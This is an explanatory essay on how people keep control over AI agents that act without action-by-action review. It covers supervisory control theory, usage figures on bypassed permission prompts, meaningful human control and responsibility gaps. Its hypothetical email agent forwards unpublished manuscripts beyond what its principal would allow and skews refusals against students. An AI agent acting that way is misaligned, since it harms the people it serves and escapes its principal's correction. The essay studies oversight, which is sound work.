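# Human control over AI agents that act without review

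## What it means to delegate to an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a task by taking a series of actions with tools. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, but the same model with access to a mailbox can search the mail, write a reply and send it. OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. Kolt's law article *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes it ordering groceries and booking flights by typing and clicking in a web browser. People now use agents mostly for programming, and increasingly for customer service, sales and finance. An agent may take ten or a hundred actions between one human instruction and the next. The problem of human control is whether the person who delegated the task still governs what the agent does in their name, and what governing it would require.

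### How an agent works

A person writes a task in ordinary language. The model drafts a plan, often splitting the task into smaller ones, and then issues a tool call, which is a structured request such as "list the free hours in this calendar". Software around the model carries out the request and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and issues the next call, and this cycle repeats until the task is complete, an obstacle prevents further progress, or the model stops to ask the person a question.

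In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the AI company Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. Each user instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. In an earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median run after an instruction lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 11% of stops were to request approval or confirmation.

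The principal is the person who set the agent's task and on whose behalf it acts. The term comes from law and economics. Kolt quotes the American legal definition, under which an agency relationship arises when one person agrees that another shall act on her behalf "and subject to the principal's control", and the other consents. This definition requires two consenting people, so it applies to software only by analogy, but it makes control part of delegation.

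A permission prompt is an agent's request for the principal to approve a single action before the agent takes it. In action-by-action review, the principal answers a prompt for every action. An agent's trajectory is the whole series of actions it takes during a task or period of time, and it can go wrong even when every action looks fine.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research group leader who delegates her professional correspondence to an agent. The agent sorts the mail, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines low-priority requests and forwards whatever needs her attention. It runs all the time and handles dozens of items an hour. Her correspondents are collaborators, students, journalists and administrative staff, and she may not always tell one of them what she may tell another.

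If a professor approves every action her email agent takes, at forty items an hour she gets a prompt every minute and a half and might as well do the mail herself. If she instead looks over the totals once a week, she will see how many meetings the agent declined, but probably not that most of the refusals went to her students, whose requests tend to come at short notice and lose out to older commitments. She would reject this pattern at once if she saw it, even though each refusal had a decent reason.

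### What older work on delegation offers

People supervised work that they did not do themselves long before language models, and three bodies of theory describe how. The one closest to machines comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT who studied remotely operated undersea vehicles in the 1970s. In 1983 he chaired a workshop for the US National Research Council's Committee on Human Factors, whose report sets out what a person does when a computer runs the process and the person only supervises. There are five functions:

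1. Plan: decide what the computer should do, and set subgoals.
2. Teach (the report's word is "instruct"): put the plan into the computer.
3. Monitor: watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments.
4. Intervene: break in to stop a task, start another or handle an emergency.
5. Learn: draw on experience to plan better next time.

The functions run at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting are continual, intervention leads back to new instructions after a while, and learning feeds into planning only at long intervals. In a later note (*Automation*), Sheridan added a sixth function, diagnosing problems, between monitoring and intervening.

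The Committee on Human Factors took the term "supervisory control" from the way a manager works with staff, who turn general directives into detailed action and send back summaries. The committee accepted that a supervisor can be in charge of a system even though they "cannot simultaneously be aware of all events" in it.

Baum and colleagues map the five functions of Sheridan's framework onto an agent's run, with planning and teaching before it, monitoring and intervening during it, and learning after it. The functions fit well except for monitoring. Sheridan's framework was developed around power plants, aircraft and undersea vehicles, where instruments show whether the process is within bounds, but no instrument shows whether an agent declined the right meeting. This is a difference of degree, since according to the report of Sheridan's workshop, real systems already had about as many objectives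 as they had people, none of them exactly stated. Close monitoring also defeats the purpose of delegating, as the group leader's forty prompts an hour show, and people's attention fades anyway when they watch a mostly reliable machine. Baum and colleagues conclude that supervision has to shift toward planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

Teaching has also changed since 1983, when an operator programmed a controller, which then executed the program. A principal now writes a paragraph of English, and the agent's behaviour depends on how the model interprets it.

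In the 1950s, Peter Drucker advised managers to set goals and constraints, leave the subordinate to work, and judge the results. Such loose instructions work with a human subordinate because she has absorbed, over years of training and office life, a great deal that nobody wrote down, and because the manager can ask whether she sees why something matters. Baum and colleagues point out that a manager cannot rely on either with an AI agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an agent does not know an organisation's standards of conduct unless somebody supplies them, faces no real consequences for breaking them, and may interpret a task in a way that no employee would. For example, an agent may need written instructions to give an appointment to a student whose thesis is due on Friday, which a human secretary would know to do without being told.

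In economics, principal-agent theory, as Michael Jensen and William Meckling formulated it in 1976, deals with a principal who delegates decisions to an agent whose interests or information differ from her own. This arrangement has three costs: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on showing good faith, and the "residual loss", which is the value lost because the agent's decisions still differ from those the principal would have made. The usual remedy is to align their interests through pay, such as bonuses or shares.

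An AI agent has no salary to adjust, so the remedy fails. The problem remains even when the agent has no interests of its own and so no motive to shirk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the principal can never write down her objective completely, and that the agent acts on information she never sees and might have rejected, such as a claim on a vendor's web page. Economic theory already allowed for this. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that an agent whose incentives match the principal's exactly can still do what she does not want, because the two have different information. Baum and colleagues would replace the assumption of rival interests with the assumption that the agent may have dispositions, acquired in training or developed since, that diverge from what the principal set down.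 Kolt also doubts the other standard remedies, monitoring and enforcement, because they may not work on agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions people cannot interpret.

Two ideas from economics do apply to AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the first, a trade-off in which a principal who lets the agent do more without asking has less to review but stands to lose more when something goes wrong. The second is Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI. The group leader keeps the right to overrule any reply, but that right is worth little because she has not read the mail the agent processed and so does not know when a reply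 needs overruling.

### In, on and over the loop

Writers on automation describe a person's position with terms that refer to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) complain in *Preposition Salad* that these terms are used inconsistently. The terms become clearer when one asks when the person acts and what happens if she does nothing.

A human in the loop must act before each action can take effect. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares this person to a gate. The clearest example is someone who reviews every action, but a required signature also counts as a gate, even if the person signs without thinking.

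A human on the loop acts while the system runs or afterwards. The system goes ahead by default, and she can stop or redirect it. If she watches live, she can prevent an action, but if she only reads the logs on Friday, she can only change what happens from then on. Baum and Laux focus on whether she can step in before the action takes effect, however long that takes. For example, if the secretary agent holds its replies in an outbox until evening, the group leader can still catch a bad one at six o'clock, before it is sent.

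A human over the loop acts before the run begins. In *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026) say this person has power over the system's goals and constraints. Baum and Laux call much the same thing "anticipatory" and classify it as a kind of on-the-loop control, provided the person can inspect what the system did and revise the constraints. If nobody can revise the constraints, setting them is part of design rather than a form of control.

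One person can hold all three positions at once. The group leader might insist on approving anything addressed to a journalist, watch the calendar as it fills, and set a rule in advance that unpublished manuscripts never leave the group.

### How much people leave unreviewed

The most detailed public figures on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code. When Anthropic published its first study in February 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions still turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns (the work between an instruction and the agent's next stop), compared with about 5% for new users.

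Anthropic interprets the two trends together as experienced users switching from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in. In the terms above, they move from in the loop to on the loop. That may well be right, but the interruption figures are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Much of this is ordinary collaboration, and experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more of it. In the other 91% of turns, where users did not interrupt, the log is the same whether the user watched closely and saw nothing wrong or was not watching.

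Human review also becomes less common as tasks get more complex. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier used to detect human involvement sometimes found it where there was none.

By the middle of the year, many users had turned off permission prompts for whole classes of action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell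 commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts bypassed. Users approved 97% of the prompts that still appeared.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, so that a separate program allows or blocks each action in place of a person. The program looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If the agent can make no progress after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval. In late October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

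All of this data comes from one company, and the August figures appeared in an announcement of the product change that they support. The data is also mostly about coding, where skipping the review of each action is less risky because a programmer can test and review the code before release. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions it sampled across its customers' agents were irreversible, and its example of an irreversible action was sending an email to a customer. Sending emails is most of what the secretary agent does. So the figures are good evidence that people quickly give up action-by-action review where mistakes are easy to find and undo, but much weaker evidence about how they would supervise an agent that handles their correspondence.

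The sessions that Anthropic analysed show which of Sheridan's five supervisory functions people still perform. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do and what would count as done) but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. People still do most of the planning and teaching. Their monitoring has become patchy, and since August a program has done much of it by default, along with some of the intervening. A plant supervisor in 1983 did not see everything either, but was still in control. Which of the five functions must a person still perform to be in control of an agent?

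## When a person counts as being in control

Sheridan's list describes what supervisors do, but not how much of that a person could give up and still be in control. Philosophers have studied this question for about a decade under the name "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons. In the best-known account, control depends more on whether the system responds to human reasons, and whether somebody understands it well enough to answer for what it does, than on how often a person steps in.

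### From weapons to a general standard

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human involvement. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 began publishing papers calling for international law to require meaningful human control over every individual attack. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, explain why the word "meaningful" was needed. A soldier who presses the fire button whenever a computer prompts him, with no clear idea of what he is firing at, is present and causes the shot, but he does not meaningfully control the attack.

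Governments quickly took up the phrase "meaningful human control" because it left room for some autonomy in weapons, people without technical training could understand it, and diplomats could use it without defining "autonomy". Researchers then applied the idea elsewhere. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) covers its use in automated driving and robot-assisted surgery. In the United Nations talks on weapons, the wording has since changed, though the underlying idea is much the same. According to Wood (2026), the expert group's 2025 text uses "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some states had come to find the older phrase too political.

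For several years, nobody had a detailed theory of what "meaningful human control" meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) supplied one, and much later work starts from it. It draws on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of when a person controls her own actions. On their view, the process that produces an action has to respond to reasons, and it has to be the person's own. A man with agoraphobia who cannot make himself go into the street to rescue someone fails the first condition. His own mind causes his behaviour, but a strong reason to act does not move him. A brainwashed person fails the second, because his behaviour responds to somebody else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine to which people delegate as part of the process by which those people act, and they apply the same two conditions to it.

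### Tracking and tracing

Their first condition, tracking, is that a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds "demonstrably and verifiably" to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances.

The test for this comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a man watches Federer serve for the match in a Wimbledon final, switches off the television and concludes that Federer has won. In fact rain had stopped play and the BBC was showing last year's final, which Federer also won. Play later resumes, and Federer does win. The man's belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost, so he does not know it. Nozick concluded that knowledge has to vary with the facts. Applied to a delegated system, the test has two halves:

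- If the relevant reasons were different in a way that mattered, the system would behave differently.
- If the reasons were the same but the surroundings varied, the system would still act on them.

The system has to track the facts as well as the reasons. A secretary agent that confuses two students with the same surname gets a fact wrong. It could also know which student is writing and still fail to track the reasons, by giving no weight to her thesis being due on Friday.

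The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving. The driver could not make responsible choices when he crashed, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving.

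Tracing fails if these two kinds of understanding belong to different people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commander's business, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overrates the weapon. Neither the programmers nor the commander satisfies the condition. The same could easily happen with a secretary agent. The company that sells it may know roughly how often the model misjudges a request, but assign responsibility to the customer in its terms of service. The customer knows she must answer to her students, but assumes the agent is about as reliable as a good secretary.

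Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Tracking depends on how the system would behave if circumstances were different, whether or not anyone is watching. Tracing depends on a person's understanding, which she may have acquired long before the system acts. Some critics of autonomous weapons argued that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Others replied that commanders keep control if they follow proper targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the second group that control does not require closeness in space or time, but they doubt that commanders following existing procedures would understand the weapons well enough to satisfy tracing.

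The account also doesn't specify whose reasons a system has to track. A system may satisfy the condition by following its designers or the legislature, even when it doesn't follow the person operating it. This is sensible for a self-driving car, which should obey traffic law even if its passenger wants to speed. But it means that a personal agent can be under human control without being under its principal's control. For example, a secretary agent that followed its manufacturer's policies strictly and the group leader's wishes only loosely would be under human control, but mostly the manufacturer's rather than the group leader's.

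Human control over a system does not make the system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. They say she is guilty because the weapon is under her control.

### Proximal and distal reasons

People usually have several reasons for the same action, and a system may respond to some and miss others. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) gives the example of a driver who turns right to leave the motorway, but also to get home, go to bed early, and do well at work the next day. The paper places such reasons on a scale from proximal to distal. Proximal reasons are simple and close to the action, such as the intention to steer right. Distal reasons are broader, usually formed earlier, and explain many actions. Plans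 are fairly distal, and values and social norms are even more so.

They apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla in "Autopilot" mode failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention, and the car had in fact warned him several times to take the wheel. In terms of proximal reasons, the car was under his control, because it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car was not built to act on that intention once he had stopped responding. A car built to do so could, for instance, have slowed down gradually and pulled into the emergency lane. A standard based only on whether the brake and the wheel work would count this driver as in control until the crash.

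Baum and colleagues apply the distinction to agents, where the gap is wider because an agent makes many small choices. Their main example is the secretary agent's week of refusals, which mostly affected students.

This can happen without any bias against students. Suppose the agent declines a meeting only when the requested hour is taken, and truthfully gives that as the reason. Collaborators and journalists write three weeks ahead, when a fifth of the group leader's hours are taken. Students write the day before, when four fifths are taken. If collaborators and journalists together send twenty requests and students also send twenty, the agent declines four requests from collaborators and journalists and sixteen from students.

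By this test, the agent tracks the proximal reason, because it would have accepted the meeting if any of those hours had been free. But it would have sent the same sixteen refusals even if the group leader had cared nothing about supervising students. Her commitment to her students, one of her most important reasons for keeping office hours, made no difference to what the agent did.

Reviewing each action might not have helped her, because she could well have approved all sixteen refusals if she had seen them one at a time among hundreds of other prompts. Nothing was wrong with any single refusal. Baum and colleagues give a second case with the same structure. The agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to a colleague who has asked for it and whose question it bears on. After half a dozen such favours, confidential work is circulating far more widely than the group leader would ever have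 allowed. In both cases she would object to the overall course of the agent's actions. Baum and colleagues conclude that the agent needs her distal reasons before it starts work, in a written form that she can revise.

### Which reasons, and whose

The word "reason" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is what a person takes herself to be acting on, and a normative reason is something that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves her. The two often differ. Suppose the group leader is flattered by press attention and has always found time for journalists. An agent that learned from her old calendars would put journalists first. It would be tracking her motivating reasons, even though she might have much stronger normative reasons to see her students.

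The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp, whose argument Baum and colleagues take up, holds that a system must track normative reasons. The theory of responsibility behind tracking supports his view. A person with a severe addiction acts on motives all the time but lacks the ability to respond to the good reasons she has for stopping. She would count as being in control if responding to motives were enough.

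But Veluwenkamp also points out that this creates a difficulty. On many moral theories, including most forms of consequentialism, good reasons are "agent-neutral", meaning they apply to everyone. If a student will suffer from missing a meeting, the group leader and the software company have the same reason to prevent it. Tracking was supposed to help us determine whose agent it is and who should answer for it, but we can't determine either from knowing that the agent tracks a reason everyone shares.

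Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons apply to the principal because of her roles. The group leader ought to make time for these students because she is their supervisor, and ought to keep this manuscript private because her institution has a confidentiality policy. Even if both norms ultimately rest on reasons that apply to everyone, they bind her in particular because of the positions she holds. Baum and colleagues accept that this limits their account to cases where the principal has such a role. The limit matters little for the correspondence of a professor, doctor or lawyer, but it matters more when someone asks an agent to find a cheap flight, because being a traveler carries few duties.

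Veluwenkamp prefers a different solution, in which tracing alone determines who is responsible and tracking determines only whether the system responds to the right considerations. The case of the unlawful commander supports this division. Her weapon serves her motives perfectly but no good reason, so it fails the tracking condition if tracking means tracking good reasons. If responsibility depended on tracking, she would then seem to escape responsibility for an attack she planned. Under Veluwenkamp's division she is still responsible, because she understood the weapon and knew that others would hold her to account.

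### Four properties to build in

Tracking and tracing are hard to turn into a specification. An engineer who reads that a system should respond to the relevant person's moral reasons will want to know who that person is and how software should recognise a moral reason. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), written by a group of engineers, designers and philosophers at Delft, raises these questions and answers with four properties that developers can work towards. They apply to the secretary agent roughly as follows.

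1. **An explicit moral domain.** Developers and users state the morally loaded situations in which the system ought to operate, and it stays within them. The idea extends a practice from automated driving, where manufacturers specify the roads and weather a car can handle. What a system can do and what it ought to do are different limits: a hammer can injure someone, but its proper use is on nails. The secretary agent may be perfectly able to answer a student's complaint of harassment, and should still leave it alone.
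2. **Compatible representations.** The people and the AI system need appropriate pictures of what they are dealing with, and the pictures have to fit together. If the group leader thinks of "low priority" as meaning unimportant and the agent treats it as meaning recent, they will disagree without noticing.
3. **Responsibility in proportion to power.** A person should carry only as much responsibility as her ability and her authority to control the system allow.
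4. **Explicit links to responsible people.** Each thing the system does should connect to something done by a person who knows that she is morally responsible.

A developer can use these properties to find out what is missing, but not to determine how much of each is enough. The third property also rules out giving a person responsibility but very little control, which organisations may find tempting.

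### Who answers when nobody is at fault

We normally hold people responsible for harm that they could foresee and had some control over. Delegating to an agent makes any single action harder to foresee and control. If the secretary agent sends a confidential draft to the wrong person, the group leader will not have seen the message before it was sent, and perhaps no one at the software company could have predicted the mistake. Apparently nobody is then responsible for the harm, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Worry about such gaps did much to make the idea of meaningful human control popular.

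Putting a person next to the machine and blaming her is a bad way to close the gap. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers, even though she had little power over what happened. Tesla's defence after the 2016 crash comes close to this. Calvert reports three roles that the researchers Amoroso and Tamburrini give a human in a weapon system: to act as a fail-safe, to attract accountability, and to exercise moral agency. A person is a crumple zone if she attracts accountability but can neither act as a fail-safe nor exercise moral agency.

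The group leader's position could be fairer than that. Kiener (2024), also one of Baum's co-authors, starts from a famous example by Bernard Williams, in which a blameless lorry driver runs over a child. Williams used the case to describe a regret that the driver would feel and a bystander would not. Kiener thinks the driver also owes an account of what happened, although he did nothing wrong, and calls this responsibility strict moral answerability. "Strict" comes from law, where an offence is strict if guilt does not depend on intention, recklessness or negligence.

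Baum and colleagues set out an objection based on David Shoemaker's theory of responsibility. Shoemaker argues that to be answerable for something, a person needs access to the reasons against doing it, which requires opportunity as well as ability. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, nobody had the opportunity to respond to those reasons. The driver had no way of knowing that a child was about to run out, so he could not have acted on that fact and is not answerable for the harm.

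Kiener accepts that people are answerable for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, but holds that this opportunity can come before the harm. A driver who has his brakes serviced and keeps to the speed limit because he might otherwise run someone over is already responding to the reasons against doing so. He had that opportunity even if he had no chance to avoid the child he hits. Similarly, a principal who sets up an agent can take precautions against leaks in general. If a leak then happens by a route nobody could have anticipated, she still had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against leaks, and she owes her colleague an explanation.

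The reply works as long as there is a reasonable way to say which type of harm the person had to guard against. If the type is too broad ("harm to others"), everyone is answerable for nearly everything that follows from what they do. If it is too narrow ("a leak by this exact route"), no one could have prepared for it, so the person had no earlier opportunity to guard against it. Baum and colleagues define the type by the person's role, so drivers must guard against collisions and supervisors against neglecting their students. That seems right for established roles, but people have delegated to AI agents for only a couple of years, and there is little agreement yet on what a principal must guard against in that role.

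Strict answerability is appealing largely because it demands so little. It requires a person to give reasons when someone with standing asks for them, and the students whom the agent turned away have that standing. Baum and colleagues say that the group leader can reply in several ways. She can justify the refusals by showing that they were right given her other commitments. She can offer an excuse, conceding that something went wrong but denying that she deserves blame, perhaps because she could not reasonably have known that her instructions had a gap. She may be able to show that the harm fell outside her role, or that the agent did not cause it. If none of these replies is available, she can apologise. Blame becomes appropriate only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. She cannot refuse to answer the students on the grounds that she is unable to reconstruct what the agent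 was weighing.

Baum and colleagues leave open the question of legal liability. Who has to pay compensation, and how much, depends on rules about contracts, products and negligence. They do say that holding one person answerable does not make another less answerable. This is the main protection against the crumple zone. If the group leader wrote sensible instructions and the software failed to follow them, she and the company can each owe a full account, and neither can avoid giving one by pointing to the other.

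Strict answerability therefore closes the responsibility gap without showing that anyone was in control. The lorry driver is answerable for an event he could not control. A principal who took every precaution on Monday may have no control over her agent by Wednesday, and she will still owe her students an explanation. So an organisation that can name the person who answers for an agent has not yet shown that this person controls it.

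### Whether the standard is definite enough

Critics often complain that people demand meaningful human control without saying what would satisfy the demand. Wood makes this complaint about the campaign papers that launched the idea, especially those of Article 36 and Human Rights Watch. Wood argues that where these papers were specific, and called for human control over each individual attack, they were in effect calling for a ban. Their demand would rule out even anti-missile defences that armed forces have used for decades and that must fire faster than a person can decide.

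The complaint does not apply in the same way to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who state their conditions and whom Wood credits with a solid philosophical grounding. But their account is still somewhat vague, because they say that the required degree of responsiveness depends on the context and that people will have to set a reasonable threshold in practice. Seven years later, Calvert complains that the concept still gives too little guidance to anyone building a safety-critical system.

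By this standard, the group leader was not in control of the secretary agent during the week described above, because it would have refused the same sixteen students whatever she cared about. She could check this by running the agent twice on a copy of that week's mail, with and without a sentence about the importance of her students, and comparing the refusals. If adding the sentence reduced the refusals to nine, neither this standard nor any other definition of control would settle whether she was in control. Someone would have to decide whether nine is too many.

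Wood also objects to tracking itself, because people control many things that track no moral reasons. Wood's example is an office thermostat set to 72°F. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and may fall ill if the room is too cold, so the owner has a moral reason to turn up the heating. The thermostat cannot respond to that reason, but Wood says it is still under its owner's control, and if the owner forgets about the colleague, the failure is the owner's. Wood thinks this holds even for a "smart" thermostat that learns how warm its owner feels and that the owner can adjust only in the early morning.

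Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a partial reply, since their "system" includes the people as well as the device. An office whose occupant remembers to turn the dial does respond to the colleague's illness. The example still usefully separates control over a tool from control over how the tool's work affects people. The difference hardly matters for a thermostat, because it does one thing and its owner can easily work out who will be cold. But the group leader has handed over hundreds of choices between people who have claims on her, and she cannot work out the results in advance. She controls the agent in Wood's sense once she understands its limits and sets it running within them, but she controls how it treats her students only if it also tracks her reasons for seeing them.

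### Luck, and agents that nobody can stop

Suppose the secretary agent had treated the students well, but only because it favoured short messages and students happened to write short ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an image classifier with the same defect. It seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error, but it was actually detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. An agent that favours short messages would likewise turn away the first student who explained a problem at length. The agent produces the results that the group leader wants without tracking her reasons, so by this standard it is not under her control.

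A harder case is an agent that responds to the students' needs in many kinds of circumstances because of a disposition it acquired in training, which the group leader doesn't know about. The agent passes Nozick's test, but she was lucky to have bought one that does. The words "demonstrably and verifiably" in the tracking condition seem to exclude this case. There is a practical reason to exclude it, since the next version of the model may lack the disposition and she would have no way of noticing. This partly answers the question about Sheridan's five functions. A person can leave most of the monitoring to others, or to software, and stay in control, but only if she or someone she relies on learns from what the agent did.

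Luck also affects how well her instructions turn out, because she writes them without knowing which cases will come up. Two equally careful people may get very different results. Baum and colleagues accept this. In their view, luck doesn't change whether she has to answer, though it may affect how good an answer she can give.

Wood argues that a person can control a weapon even if she cannot recall it after launch. She has to understand its limits and choose the place, the time and the kinds of target so that it does what she intends. Soldiers already use grenades and long-range artillery this way. Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, because the person who launched them can no longer predict what they will do. In Wood's view, an officer who defers to a computer's list of recommended targets has also handed over his judgement, even if he approves every strike himself.

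This is persuasive for grenades. But tracking depends on what the system would do if the relevant reasons were different, and reasons can change after the launch. A system that nobody can stop or redirect cannot respond to a change that it was not built to detect. This matters little for a grenade, which explodes within seconds, but a secretary agent may run for months. In that time a student may fall ill, a confidential manuscript may be published, or the group leader may decide that she has given enough interviews. If she can neither stop the agent nor give it new instructions, it will go on acting for the reasons she had when she set it up.

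## The view that a person should decide every consequential action

An agent could keep up with its principal's changing reasons by stopping to ask her before it does anything consequential. On this view, the secretary agent may search, sort and draft on its own, but the group leader makes each consequential decision herself when it comes up. Few who hold this view want a prompt for every action, because people tend to approve without reading after many prompts, a problem called approval fatigue. They want her to save her attention for the actions that deserve it.

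### Why the decision should be hers

Developers cannot test an agent on everything it might do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, attribute this to the flexibility that makes agents useful. People use agents in situations that nobody specified in advance, so nobody can list every possible sequence of actions or failure. Testing long runs also costs much more than testing single answers, and most organisations that deploy agents cannot afford to do it thoroughly. The paper concludes that someone has to judge an agent's actions while it is running.

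Some mistakes cannot be undone, so reviewing them afterwards is too late. If the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, the group leader cannot make the recipient forget it. *Metis AI* (2026) borrows a point from the economics of investment, where an irreversible decision with an uncertain outcome resembles a financial option, because acting gives up the chance to wait and choose later. The paper adds that AI systems built to maximise expected results tend to commit too early. This need not be true of every such system, since a designer can count the value of waiting among the results. But an agent told to "clear my inbox" gets credit for replying and none for holding back.

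A third argument would apply even to an agent that never made mistakes. In *The Interposition Problem*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, Valente (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to "handle my inbox for the week". The agent judges one message urgent and sends a reply that commits the user to a meeting, a payment or a public position. The user authorised the agent, but in Valente's words "did not author that decision".

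*Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu, 2026) reaches a related conclusion from theories of how organisations delegate. Mateescu argues that to authorise a product to act for you, you must be able to determine which activities you are handing over and to take them back. Accepting its general terms is not enough. Mateescu adds four further conditions for legitimate delegation: clear limits on what the agent may do, records that let you work out what it did and why, a way to interrupt or contest its actions, and enough continued involvement that you can still judge them. Without that involvement, people remain formally responsible for results they had less and less part in producing.

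Mateescu's conditions do not require a person to make each decision, and people often stand by decisions that others made for them. An executive whose secretary books her a lunch has no reason to object that she didn't arrange it herself. The argument from authorship is much stronger when part of a decision's value lies in who makes it. If a group leader ends a ten-year collaboration, her colleague is entitled to think that the leader made that decision herself, even if the agent could predict it accurately. The argument therefore covers fewer actions than the argument from testing, but it will not weaken as agents become more reliable.

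Some who hold the view also want to limit how much agents can do by themselves. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank systems by what the model controls. At the lowest level, its output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, it chooses between branches of the program, then which tools to call, then which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, which they argue nobody should build, it writes and runs new code "beyond predefined constraints". They considered fourteen values, including privacy, safety and accuracy, and judged that the risks to people grow as people give up control. They found no clear benefit that only full autonomy would bring.

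The paper's assessment is qualitative and doesn't measure how much risk each level adds. Programming agents now write and run code all day, so much depends on which constraints count as "predefined". The paper's historical example is an American false alarm around 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. A principal who reads a permission prompt often has no second source of information to compare, only the agent's description of what it is about to do.

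### What makes an action consequential

Valente sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them, how much they affect the user's interests, whether they express something essential about who the user is, and whether a person has time to review them.

The first property is less simple than it sounds. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for truly undoing an action:

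- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
- The principal can restore that state without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

The secretary agent can undo a change to a private calendar entry but not an email that has arrived, even if it can delete the message from the server. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in the highest of their five classes.

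By that standard, almost everything the secretary agent does is irreversible, and the group leader again gets a prompt every minute and a half. The severity of the consequences has to count as well. Sending a misspelt thank-you note is irreversible but trivial. A large order can cause serious trouble before the refund arrives, even if it is fully refundable. Waghmare and Sufi therefore assess severity separately from reversibility.

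Finally, an action can count as consequential because it affects other people or makes a commitment in the principal's name. *Delegation Rights* (2026) would require separate confirmation for legally binding submissions, medical and legal communications, messages that materially affect third parties, irreversible payments, and the deletion of important data. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, lets agents carry out low-risk, reversible actions automatically but requires explicit confirmation for real-world commitments.

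Users seem to want to confirm roughly the same actions that this view reserves for a person. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that high stakes alone did not make them want confirmation. The task the researchers framed as highest-stakes scored like the low-stakes ones. Trust fell for a different task, whose result was harder to reverse and visible to other people. The two tasks differed in several other ways, so the study cannot show which difference mattered.

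Valente goes further and proposes a "non-delegable core" of actions that no agent should take alone, even with the user's consent. These include ending important relationships, making high-stakes public statements and entering binding contracts. This proposal is hard to defend with an argument from authorship. If the group leader, knowing the risks, decides to let an agent sign routine equipment contracts, she authored that decision, and the ban would override it. The ban needs a different defence, such as protecting the other party to the contract.

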